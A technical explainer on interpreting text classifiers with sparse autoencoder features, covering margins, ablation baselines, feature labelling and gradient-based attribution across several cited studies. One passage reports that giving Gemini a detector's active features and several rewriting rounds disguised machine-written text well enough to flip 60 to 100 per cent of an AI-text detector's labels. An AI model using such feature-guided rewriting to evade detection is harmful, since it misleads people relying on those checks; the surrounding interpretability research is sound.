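# Circuit-Level Explanations of Text Classifier Decisions Using Sparse Autoencoder Features

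## Text classifiers, sparse autoencoders and what a circuit explanation claims

A text classifier assigns a passage a label from a fixed list, such as "toxic" or "not toxic" for a comment. Most strong classifiers today are neural networks, which convert the text into vectors, long lists of numbers with no evident meaning, before producing a label. A circuit-level explanation is an attempt to identify the internal features that produced one such label and to describe how features in earlier layers of the network affected features in later ones. The features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small additional network trained to rewrite the classifier's vectors as sums of a few recurring directions.

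### Where a classifier's decision is read

The networks in question are transformers, which first cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Each token becomes a vector, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers (12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT). In each layer, an attention block lets every token's vector take in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward block, or MLP, transforms each vector separately. Each block adds its output to the token's existing vector, and the running total that passes through the network is called the residual stream. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream as accumulated information, whereas the output of a single attention or MLP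 block shows only what that block contributed. Information that layer 3 adds can stay in the stream until layer 9 uses it.

BERT is an encoder, so each token can draw on the words to its left and right. To turn it into a classifier, Devlin and colleagues put a special classification token in front of every text and multiplied the final-layer vector at that position by an added weight matrix, the classification head, which has one row per label. This gives one number per label, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Fine-tuning adjusts the head and the whole encoder together on labelled examples. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) points out that the head receives a single token's vector, so whatever matters in a review has to reach that position by the last layer. The same construction works on a language model. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors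 with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) replaced the next-word output of Gemma-2-2b with a classification head that separates human-written from machine-written text.

A language model can also classify text with its next-word output left in place. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, which *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024) defines as the unnormalised log-probability that the token comes next. The user writes a prompt that contains the text and asks for a label. The procedure in *BTZSC* (2026) runs the model once, takes the logits at the final position, applies a softmax over only the tokens that stand for labels, and picks the most probable one, even if some other token has a higher logit. The final position is the token just before the label would appear. In a left-to-right model, an earlier position would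 not work because its vector cannot draw on the tokens that come after it.

A linear classifier on a frozen model is the simplest of the designs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built one on Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. They averaged the residual stream after the next-to-last layer over all the tokens of the biography and fitted a logistic regression to the average. The decision therefore depends on the activations at every token, and the model's last layer doesn't affect it. They also tried using only the final token and got slightly worse results.

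These differences affect what an explanation has to cover. With an averaging classifier, a feature on the word "superb" can influence the label from its own token position. In fine-tuned BERT, the same feature can do so only if attention carries its information to the classification token, so an explanation that omits this transfer is incomplete.

### The margin

To explain a decision one needs a number that measures how firmly the classifier made it. That number here is the margin: the logit of the label under explanation minus the logit of its strongest rival. If $z_k$ is the logit of label $k$ and $y$ is the label to explain, then

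$$m = z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k .$$

A positive margin means the classifier outputs $y$. With two labels, the rival is the other label, and a logistic regression with a single output, like the one on Pythia-70M, gives the margin directly.

The margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities. Softmax divides every label's exponentiated logit by the same total, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) shows that this total cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another. A margin of 2 means that the label is about 7.4 times as probable as its rival.

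The probability itself is a poor measure of an intervention's effect when the classifier is confident, because it hardly changes. For example, if an intervention reduces a two-label classifier's margin from 6 to 4, the margin falls by a third, but the probability of the label falls only from 99.8 to 98.2 per cent. The problem is common in practice. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), in which language models judged actions acceptable or unacceptable, measured differences in log-probability because the probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1 in 59 per cent of the examples.

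With language models, one label can have several spellings. *Rule vs.Consequence* adds up the probabilities of "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes" before taking the logarithm, and does the same for the opposite answer. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) averages the logits on each side, though each side usually has one member, such as "Positive" and "Negative". The two methods can give different results on the same text because the most probable spelling dominates a sum, while an average gives every spelling equal weight.

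### From neurons to features

Researchers first tried using individual neurons as the units of explanation, meaning single coordinates of the network's internal vectors. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) describes the results as mixed and attributes this to polysemanticity, which means that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has coordinates by giving each concept its own direction, at an angle to the axes. Each coordinate then helps represent many concepts.

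Marks and colleagues asked human raters to score neurons and SAE features from 0 to 100 for interpretability. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6 and randomly chosen features 52.8. Among the 30 units with the largest estimated effect on the biography task, the gap was much wider, with neurons averaging 36.0 and features 81.5. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, not a random sample of people, and a high score shows only that a unit looked coherent to them, not that they understood it correctly. The case against neurons is also not settled, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) takes the other side.

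An SAE looks for the directions themselves. Let $x$ be the vector at one token in one layer. The SAE's encoder computes a longer vector $f$ of feature activations,

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original:

$$x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon .$$

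Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $v_i$ of one feature, and the entry $f_i$ is that feature's activation on this token. So the decoder's equation expresses $x$ as a weighted sum of directions, $\sum_i f_i v_i$, plus a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ and an error term $\varepsilon$, the part of $x$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1, \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

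The first term of the loss penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises total activation, which pushes most entries of $f$ to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them. Some SAEs drop this penalty and fix the number of active features instead. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) takes this approach with a BERT model that sorts news articles by topic. The SAE rewrites each 768-number vector using a dictionary of 6,144 features, exactly 8 of which are active on any token.

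In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, the error term $\varepsilon$ accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in $x$, and they kept it in the calculation as a separate component. With $\varepsilon$ included, the right-hand side of the decoder's equation equals $x$ exactly, so one can substitute it into the running classifier without changing any output. One can then ablate a feature by replacing its activation with a baseline value such as zero. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that if one also discards $\varepsilon$ at this point, the change in the output mixes the effect of the feature with damage from poor reconstruction.

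A linear classifier shows what the error term can do. Suppose that the SAE sits at the very layer where the classifier takes its input, and that the margin on a one-token text is $m = w \cdot x + c$ for some weight vector $w$ and constant $c$. Substituting the decoder's equation gives

$$m = \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot v_i) + w \cdot \varepsilon + w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + c .$$

For a longer text, the terms with $f_i$ and $\varepsilon$ are averaged over its tokens. Each feature contributes its activation times the dot product of its direction and the classifier's weights. The error also contributes to the margin, and its contribution may not be small even when $\varepsilon$ is small overall, because the training loss treats all directions alike and does not depend on $w$. The margin does not split into such a sum for features in earlier layers, because nonlinear attention and MLP blocks lie between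 those features and the output.

### How a feature gets its label

Training an SAE produces numbered features without names. To name one, people look at the texts on which it is most active and write down what these have in common. Kerrigan and colleagues show a feature that is active on strings of sports statistics, mostly in articles that the classifier correctly labels as sports. Marks and colleagues also checked which output tokens changed most in probability when they ablated a feature. A label can therefore describe what activates a feature or how the feature affects the output, and one phrase may not fit both.

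When there are thousands of features, researchers use a language model to describe them. Dugan and colleagues sorted documents by how strongly a feature was active in them, took 10 from across the range, including some where it was inactive, and cut each to a snippet around its most active token. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then wrote a description of at most 20 words. To test the description, they gave the same model only that description and 50 documents, and asked it to predict how strongly the feature was active in each. The description's score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. In their stricter setting, they kept only features whose descriptions scored above 0.7.

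This tests the description, since a vague or wrong one will predict badly. But it covers only when a feature is active and reveals little about the feature's effect on the classifier's label. Snippets can also mislead. When five doctoral students tried Kerrigan and colleagues' tool, some could not reproduce a feature's behaviour with their own texts. One likely reason is that activation on a word also depends on words outside the snippet. Marks and colleagues noticed that their raters tended to name features by topic ("text about politics") and miss grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature description as a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour, which seems right.

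### One review, explained in three ways

Take an invented review, "The plot drags, but the acting is superb", which a classifier labels positive.

Popular methods such as LIME and SHAP produce word-importance lists, which score each word by its effect on the label. "Superb" would get a large positive score, "drags" a negative one, and "but" something in between. Dugan and colleagues object that such scores don't explain why a word is predictive. Here, "superb" would get the same score whether the classifier had detected praise for the actors or had merely learned that the word is common in favourable reviews.

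A list of influential features would go further. It might contain "praise for a performance", "complaint about pace" and "contrast after a concession", each with an estimate of its effect on the margin. (Kerrigan and colleagues' tool ranks features by how often the classifier gives a certain label when they are active, which is weaker evidence because it records only association.) The list gives the reader candidate reasons but doesn't show how they interact. The contrast feature might raise the margin by itself, or it might matter only because it weakens the complaint feature.

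A circuit would settle that question. For example, in an early layer, a feature for strong praise might be active on "superb" and a feature for contrast on "but". In a later layer, at the position where the classifier's decision is read, these two would activate a feature for "favourable verdict despite a reservation", which would raise the margin. The circuit can contain exactly the same features as the list, but it also predicts that, inside the network, the verdict feature should be weaker without the praise feature.

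Anyone who offers this circuit as an explanation is making three claims:

1. These features matter: the margin would be different without them.
2. They act on one another in this order, the praise and contrast features on the verdict feature, and the verdict feature on the output.
3. They mean what their labels say.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Lamsiyah and colleagues make a similar point about sentiment: a feature may predict it, help someone steer a model towards it, or mediate the model's own decision about it, and each of these needs its own test. In the film review, the word "superb" could activate the praise feature and the verdict feature separately. Both could then raise the margin without either affecting the other, so the explanation would be right that the features matter but wrong to draw an arrow between them. A label can also be wrong even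 when the arrow is right. If the feature called "strong praise" is also active on "dreadful" and "unbearable", it tracks intensity rather than approval. Ablating it would lower this review's margin by just as much, but the explanation would still misdescribe how the classifier arrived at "positive".

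## Features that are active, predictive or influential

The circuit for the film review rests on the claim that its features matter to the margin, but even within a single layer, "matter" can mean three things. A feature is *active* on a text if its activation is above zero on at least one token. It is *predictive* if its activation correlates with a particular label across many texts. It is *influential* if removing it from the classifier's vectors and running the remaining layers changes the margin.

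Activity is the easiest of the three properties to establish and the least informative. The news classifier of Kerrigan and colleagues has 8 active features per token, so a 50-token article produces 400 activations, many of which are bound to concern punctuation or common words. A feature for full stops, for example, would be active in almost every article and so would not help predict the topic.

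A feature that is often active isn't necessarily important either. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compared how often features were active with whether they had a causal effect, across 20 SAEs. The overall rank correlation was a weak 0.24. In three of the four SAE designs it was negative, between −0.70 and −0.10, so rarely active features were more likely to have an effect. In the fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active, the correlation was 0.74. The paper's explanation is that frequently active features in a TopK SAE also tend to be strongly active, and its gradient-based estimate of effect is sensitive to strength.

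A feature can also predict the label perfectly without influencing it. Suppose two features always have the same activation, but the classifier's output depends only on the second. Both predict the label equally well, yet removing the first doesn't change the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) use this example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* and give a real one from the language model Gemma-2-9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. They ranked the model's features by how strongly their activations were associated with the output. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although this changed the internal vectors only a quarter as much. They picked the example afterwards to illustrate the point, so it doesn't show how common such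 cases are.

A feature can also be influential without being predictive. For example, a feature with the same activation on every text cannot predict any label, but removing it might shift every margin.

Lists of predictive features are still a reasonable way to find candidates. For each feature, Kerrigan and colleagues' tool SAEfarer counts the articles on which the feature is active and shows the counts in a confusion matrix, a table of predicted labels against true ones. The user picks a cell, such as science articles that the classifier labels as business, and the tool ranks features by the share of these articles that falls in that cell. Users can therefore look for features associated with the classifier's errors as well as with a label.

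The ranking loses information by ignoring how strongly a feature is active. For example, one feature's strongest activations were all on text about nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones seemed to cover international conflict in general.

In the pilot study, each of the five doctoral students had a two-hour session, with 30 minutes to explore the news classifier freely. Their ratings on a standard usability questionnaire ranged from 70 to 90 out of 100 and averaged 79, which counts as "good". They asked to see whole articles, because some features with high error rates might mark articles whose "true" label was wrong. Most also wanted to see every feature active on a given text. The study did not test whether the features influence the label.

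### Ablation, step by step

To find out whether a feature is influential, one has to intervene. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) treats this as a general rule and points to earlier experiments in which interventions had effects that nobody could have predicted from the activations. The basic intervention is ablation. For a set of features $S$ in one layer, it goes as follows:

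1. Run the classifier on the text up to the chosen layer and store the vector $x_t$ at each token position $t$.
2. Encode each vector to get its feature activations $f_t$. Decode them again and subtract the result from $x_t$, which gives the error term $\varepsilon_t$.
3. Replace the activation $f_{i,t}$ of every feature $i$ in $S$ with a baseline value $b_{i,t}$, and leave all other activations as they are.
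4. Decode the edited activations and add $\varepsilon_t$ back.
5. Run the remaining layers on the edited vectors and compute the new margin.

Because the decoder is linear, everything outside $S$ cancels, and the edited vector is

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t - \sum_{i \in S} (f_{i,t} - b_{i,t})\, v_i .$$

The margin drop is $m(x) - m(\tilde{x})$. If it is positive, the ablated features supported the label, and if it is negative, they counted against it. With more than two labels, $m(\tilde{x})$ uses whichever rival label is strongest after the ablation.

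If a feature is inactive on a text, replacing its activation with zero changes nothing, so its margin drop is zero. The encoder does not run again on the edited vector, so in an SAE with 8 active features per token, removing one leaves 7, and the next-strongest feature does not replace it.

Some experiments leave out the error term. Le Bail and colleagues run the classifier on the SAE's reconstruction and compare the result with the same reconstruction minus one feature. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) do the same with a language model in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. Both runs then contain the same reconstruction error, but the experiment measures influence in a slightly different classifier. With the SAEs Le Bail and colleagues propose, reconstruction alone left the label unchanged in 96 to 98 per cent of texts, depending on the model. In the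 remaining texts, it changed the label before any feature was removed.

Another common intervention is steering, which adds a chosen multiple of the feature's direction to the vector. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of an image encoder, prefers ablation because it has no strength to tune. This is an advantage, but the experimenter still has to choose the baseline.

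### What to put in the feature's place

Zero is the simplest baseline. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary for components such as attention heads, since there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state. Zero is easier to justify for SAE features because most features are zero on most tokens. The network therefore often processes vectors without the "strong praise" feature, for example.

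The alternative to zero ablation is to replace the feature's activation with its mean over a reference set of texts. The two baselines nearly agree for a sparse feature. If a feature has an activation of 4 on 2 per cent of tokens and is otherwise inactive, its mean is 0.08, so zero ablation removes 4 units where the feature is active and mean ablation removes 3.92. But if a feature is always active at a level between 4.8 and 5.2, zero ablation removes about 5 units and mean ablation changes the activation by at most about 0.2. Zero ablation tests whether the classifier needs the feature, while mean ablation tests whether it matters that the activation on this text differs from the usual level. Mean ablation is usually more relevant to explaining why one review was classified as positive and another was not. However, it also gives the feature a faint activation on tokens where it had none.

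A resampled baseline takes the activation from another text. For the film review, the partner could be "The plot drags, but the acting is dreadful", with each token matched to its counterpart. Every replacement value is one the network actually produces. The result shows which features account for the difference between these two reviews, so it can change with a different partner. Texts of unequal length also have no obvious token-by-token match. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* lists another option, optimal ablation, which uses the constant that least reduces the model's performance.

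An experiment on Gemma-2-2b shows how much the results of ablation can depend on the baseline. The experimenter trained an SAE on layer 12 and found a feature that is active when a recently seen word occurs again. To find which attention head in that layer drives the feature, the experimenter ablated the heads one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences with a repeated token. Using zero as the baseline suggested a simple circuit of one head and one feature, since removing head 3 cut the feature's activation by 57 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for head 0 and 12 per cent for head 6. With the mean as the baseline, removing head 3 instead raised the activation by 7 per cent. Removing head 2 now had the largest effect, an increase of 14 per cent, though it had made almost no difference under zero ablation.

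One likely reason is that a head never outputs exactly zero in training, so setting its output to zero gives the later computation a vector unlike any it received in training. Another possibility is that the feature needs the constant part of head 3's output, which mean ablation leaves in place. In that case the head matters, but it doesn't explain why the feature is active on one token and not on another. The mean came from the same artificial sequences, all of which contain a repetition, so mean ablation may also have preserved some of the signal under study. The experiment covered one layer of one model and did not include resampling. The baselines agreed for a second feature, which tracks parallel phrasing. Ablating head 6 reduced its activation by about 30 per cent under both.

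### Token positions and measures of effect

An experimenter must also decide where in the text to ablate a feature. For example, the "strong praise" feature may be active on the word "superb" but inactive at the position where the classifier's decision is read. Ablating it only at that position has no effect, while ablating it at every position might flip the label.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes two ways a feature at one position can alter the information that attention moves between tokens. The feature can change what its position takes in from other positions, or how strongly later positions attend to its position. The words that activate the feature may not show either effect.

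Guo and colleagues found that missed positions were common in their experiments. For each feature that their statistic had linked to a model's answer, they estimated the effect of ablating it at all positions except the first, and compared this with the effect predicted from the final position alone. In GPT-2 and two Gemma models, 29 to 37 per cent of the features had little or no predicted effect but a non-negligible estimated effect. Almost all of these were never active at the final position. In Llama-3.1-8B the share was only 4 per cent, but this was based on just 23 cases.

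Ablating a feature at all positions is the safer default for finding out whether it has any influence. Ablating it at a single position is more precise and suits a narrower claim, such as that the verdict feature affects the output from the token where the decision is read. An SAE trained only on that token's vector, like those of Le Bail and colleagues, allows ablation only at that position.

The effect of an ablation can be measured by label flips or by the drop in margin. A label flip is easy to understand, but it depends on how close the decision was to begin with. If an ablation lowers one review's margin from 5 to 1 and another's from 0.3 to −0.1, only the second label flips, although the first change is ten times as large. The margin drop captures both changes, but positive and negative drops cancel in an average, so a feature that strongly supports the label in half the texts and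 opposes it in the other half can appear to do nothing. Reporting the average absolute change as well avoids this. Changes in accuracy have a similar problem, because flips that correct wrong answers offset flips that introduce errors.

Averages over a dataset also understate the effect of rare features. If a feature is active in 2 per cent of texts and ablating it flips the label in 30 per cent of those, the overall flip rate is 0.6 per cent. Le Bail and colleagues therefore distinguish a global effect, averaged over all texts, from a conditional effect, averaged only over texts on which the feature is active. The conditional effect is more relevant to explaining a single decision, because the feature is active on that text.

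### Building features around the classifier's labels

Since prediction does not guarantee influence, it is worth asking what happens when researchers select features for prediction and then ablate them. ClassifSAE, the method of Le Bail and colleagues, does the selecting during training. It sets aside a small group of the SAE's features and trains a second, very simple classifier to reproduce the original classifier's labels from that group alone. The SAE and the simple classifier learn together, with the loss

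$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} .$$

The first term is the ordinary SAE loss. The second penalises disagreement with the original classifier's labels, which pushes label-relevant information into the reserved group. The third discourages features from being active on too many texts by penalising all but the strongest 10 per cent of each feature's activations in each training batch.

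Le Bail and colleagues compared ClassifSAE with an ordinary TopK SAE and three other methods on seven classifiers and four datasets (news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and tweet sentiment), using 20 features from each method. HI-Concept is the strongest of the three other methods because its training objective directly rewards an approximation of causal effect. The table gives the conditional flip rate in per cent, averaged over features and datasets.

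| Classifier | Ordinary SAE | ClassifSAE | HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (110M parameters) | 2.0 | 9.9 | 29.7 |
| DeBERTa-v3 (304M) | 3.4 | 14.0 | 33.8 |
| Pythia (410M) | 2.0 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Pythia (1B) | 4.3 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 9.0 | 12.0 | 26.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct (7B) | 11.6 | 11.3 | 16.4 |
| Llama-Instruct (8B) | 16.0 | 17.6 | 7.3 |

ClassifSAE's features are more influential than those of the ordinary SAE in six of the seven classifiers, even though its training selects features for prediction and involves no ablation. One reason may be that the features come from the last or next-to-last layer. Little computation remains there before the output, so a predictive feature is more likely to be influential than it would be in an earlier layer. The advantage nearly disappears in the two largest models, which Le Bail and colleagues also adapted to the task differently,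 by tuning a prompt instead of the whole network.

HI-Concept's features usually have larger effects than ClassifSAE's, but each is active on 39 to 62 per cent of texts, compared with 8 to 10 per cent for ClassifSAE. The texts that activate a given HI-Concept feature are also less alike in meaning. Anyone who wants to name the reasons for a decision would probably accept less influential features that they can describe.

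Dugan and colleagues go further and replace their detector of machine-written text with a logistic regression on its features. They take features from four layers of the detector, discard features with poor descriptions, and use each remaining feature's highest activation in the document as an input to the regression. A feature's influence can then be calculated directly, because setting it to zero changes the output logit by its weight times its activation.

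It is uncertain whether the rebuilt detector explains the original, even though they perform similarly. On texts like those in training, the original scored 98.0 on F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 100) and the rebuilt version scored 96.8. On an unfamiliar test set, both fell to about 75. A third detector, built from features of Gemma-2-2b before any detection training, scored 92.2 on that set. A classifier built from SAE features can therefore perform well without explaining how another classifier works.

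They tested the descriptions by paraphrasing documents. For 500 human-written and 500 machine-written documents from each of two datasets, they gave Gemini the description of one active feature and asked it to rewrite the document without that property. If the description is right, the detector's logit should change by about as much as the feature contributed. For academic peer reviews, the rank correlation between contribution and change was between 0.69 and 0.81, and the signs agreed for 89 to 99 per cent of features. For the more varied dataset, the correlation was between 0.36 and 0.62, and the signs agreed for 60 to 81 per cent.

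Rewriting a text is less precise than ablating a feature, since it can alter other features too. In the version built on the fine-tuned detector, before poorly described features were removed, rewrites on the varied dataset shifted the other features almost as much as the targeted one (0.22 against 0.25 on a normalised scale). With only well-described features left, the targeted feature shifted by 0.63 and the others by 0.27.

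Dugan and colleagues also asked Gemini to disguise whole machine-written documents as human-written. A plain request flipped at most 8.7 per cent of the labels. Giving Gemini the list of active features and three rounds of rewriting flipped 60 to 100 per cent. The extra rounds account for part of the gap, but the list also helped in a single round.

Even a feature with proven influence may be a bad reason for a decision. In the peer reviews, a feature for double colons after bold headings was active in 11 human-written documents and 54,293 written by GPT-4o, and ablating it lowered the rebuilt detector's logit by 0.67 on average. The feature is predictive and influential, but it might only be an artifact of data collection. Dugan and colleagues leave open whether a detector should use such quirks. There is a case for using them if they appear in machine-written text in every setting.

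### Predictive scores against measured effects

Prediction and influence can match much less well in an earlier layer, or when the predictive score comes from a separate model. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality* with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier on the vectors of a frozen model. Their probe separates true from false statements at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The prompts told the model to answer deceptively, and the decision to be explained was its answer, "True" or "False".

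Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 SAE features in two ways. The first ranking uses the alignment between a feature's direction $v_i$ and the probe's weights $w$, measured by $|w \cdot v_i|$. The second uses the gradient, which is how fast the model's True/False margin changes with a small change in the feature's activation. The rankings overlapped little, sharing 2 features in their top 16 and 22 in their top 200. The researchers then ablated features that ranked high in both ("shared"), features that ranked high only in the first ("probe-only") and random features. The table shows the percentage of answers that flipped.

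| Test | Shared | Ranked by the probe | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 features per set, five runs | 12.1 | 6.1 (probe's top 16) | 0.8 |
| 23 features per set, five runs | 10.5 | 5.9 (probe-only) | 1.0 |
| 28 features per set, new statements | 12.2 | 8.5 (probe-only) | 1.0 |

The convenient summary "12, 6 and 1 per cent" comes from the first row, but the middle set in that row is the probe's top 16, which overlaps with the gradient ranking. The last row is the most demanding test, because the rankings came from one half of the statements and the flips from the other. The shared features still come out ahead in that row, but by a smaller margin.

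The model still answered "True" or "False" in every case, so the flips were not caused by the model breaking down. Most flips were from "True" to "False". In a run with 800 statements, 86 answers changed in that direction and 4 changed from "False" to "True". The ablation removed evidence for "True" but did not make the model more honest, since its accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent.

Removing the probe's top features had little effect, even though it took away 13.9 per cent of the vector's length, compared with 5.7 per cent for the shared features. Low activity therefore can't fully explain the weak effect, but activity does matter. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features chosen by their contribution to the probe's output, which combines alignment with activation, 17.6 per cent of answers flipped, more than with the shared set. Removing the probe's entire direction from the vectors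 flipped 18.1 per cent. So the title slightly overstates the results. The probe had found something that the model uses, but a ranking that ignored activation picked the wrong features to represent it. Ranking by gradient alone was no better, flipping 5.4 per cent of answers. These results come from one layer of one model on one task.

Guo and colleagues explain why no predictive score can be fully reliable. Suppose that someone has recorded a network's activations and outputs on any number of texts, and let $F(x)$ be the output for activation $x$. Now consider a second network with

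$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1),$$

where $x_1$ is one of the recorded activations and $\zeta$ is perpendicular to every difference between recorded activations. The added term is zero on all the recorded texts, so the two networks agree there exactly, and so does every correlation or probe that one computes from the records. But an ablation that changes the activations by $u$ on average has effects in the two networks that differ by $u \cdot \zeta$ on average. Unless $u$ lies within the variation that the records contain, they cannot determine the effect of the ablation, not even its sign. Anyone who has the network itself can escape this problem by intervening or computing gradients.

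Guo and colleagues then measured how inaccurate the scores were in four language models on tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and simple arithmetic. For ablations of single features that had some effect, a gradient-based prediction got the sign right in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, and a linear probe in 17 to 35 per cent. The probe's result looks worse than guessing because a prediction of zero counted as wrong, and the probe predicts zero for any feature that is inactive at the final position. The probe also got the size of effects wrong. For shifts of the activations along a feature's direction, the typical gradient-based effect was only 3 to 5 per cent of what the probe implied. Much of that gap arises because features vary together, so the probe attributes the effects of some features to others.

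The choice of score also affects which features are selected. When Guo and colleagues selected sets of up to ten features, the sets chosen by gradient had larger average effects on new prompts than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights, in every combination of model and task. The gradient outperformed the statistic from the "Turkish" example in three of the four models.

SHAP can score SAE features as well as words. Xie and Al-Moubayed applied it to sentiment in film reviews, using GPT-2 Small and an SAE at layer 7. They trained probes to predict sentiment from the feature activations, then used SHAP and two related methods to divide each probe's output among the features. To measure the features' true influence, they intervened on them and recorded how this shifted GPT-2's own next-word prediction between "wonderful" and "awful". Across 116 features, SHAP's importance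 scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the steering effect, and no reliable correlation with its direction. For the non-linear probe, the three methods agreed with one another much better, at 0.42 to 0.80.

This is a hard test for SHAP, since the scores explain a probe and the interventions act on the language model. SHAP may describe the probe correctly and still be wrong about GPT-2. But researchers make the same inference from probe to model whenever they present a probe's most important features as the reasons for the model's behavior. Agreement between several methods doesn't justify that inference if they all describe the same probe.

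Xie and Al-Moubayed also found that including inactive features could make almost any score look better at predicting ablation effects than it is. With those features included, SHAP values for the individual text had a correlation of 0.41 with the size of ablation effects for the linear probe, compared with −0.27 for SHAP values averaged over many texts. But many of the features with high averages were inactive on the text in question, so ablating them had no effect by construction. Among active features only, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.29, so the text-specific values no longer predicted size better, though they still predicted the direction of the effect better. A fair comparison therefore has to leave out inactive features, because otherwise a score can do well just by separating active features from inactive ones.

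Finally, they edited sentences so that the cause of a change in sentiment was known. When they added a clause with clear sentiment, SHAP scored 0.79 at identifying the features whose activation had changed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence, the score was 0.52, although GPT-2's preference between the two words moved in the expected direction in 77 per cent of cases. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, none of which changes enough to detect. Ablation could have a similar problem. If several features together represent the praise in a review and decide its label, removing any one of them may hardly change the margin.

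## Tracing a decision across layers

Ablating features in one layer can show that they influence the margin, but not which later features they act through. To find that out, researchers join features from different layers into a graph. Each node is a feature at a particular token, and an edge from an earlier node to a later one represents a claim that the first affects the second.

The method of Marks and colleagues in *Sparse Feature Circuits* is the usual baseline for later work. They trained one SAE on the vectors that enter Pythia-70M and three for each of its six layers, one each for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. By their reported averages, almost 1,900 features are active on a typical token. Ablating these one at a time in a 20-token text would take about 37,000 runs of the model, and testing every pair would take far more, so they estimated the effects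 from gradients.

### Estimating a feature's effect

The quantity to estimate is the indirect effect. Let $a$ be a feature's activation at one token of text $x$, and let $a'$ be a replacement value. Then

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m(x \mid a \leftarrow a') - m(x),$$

where $m(x \mid a \leftarrow a')$ is the margin after someone sets the activation to $a'$ and runs the rest of the model. If $a'$ is zero, this is the margin drop from zero ablation with its sign reversed, so a feature that supports the label has a negative indirect effect.

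The replacement can also come from a second text. In one grammar example, the texts are "The teacher" and "The teachers", and $m$ is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". If a feature tracks whether the noun is plural, copying its activation from the second text into the first should raise $m$.

The attribution score is a straight-line estimate of the indirect effect:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(a) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a).$$

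The gradient $\partial m / \partial a$ multiplies the intended change in activation. One backward pass gives the gradient for every node. Scoring all the features for a pair of texts takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

The estimate fails when the margin isn't linear in the feature's activation. For example, suppose the margin rises by 2 for each unit of activation up to 1.8 and then stays flat. At an activation of 4, the gradient is zero, so the feature's attribution score is also zero, but ablating the feature would lower the margin by 3.6.

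Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}}(a) = (a' - a)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a' + \frac{k}{N}(a - a')} .$$

Marks and colleagues print the sum without the factor $1/N$ needed for an average. With their choice of $N = 10$, the example has gradients of 2 at the five points below 1.8 and zero at the other five. The average is 1, so the score is −4, close to the true −3.6.

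On 30 sentences, Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact interventions. The simple gradient was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients were much more accurate. Integrated gradients need more computation, partly because they use ten steps and partly because they require separate calculations for a node and anything that depends on it. The extra computation was manageable for a model as small as Pythia-70M.

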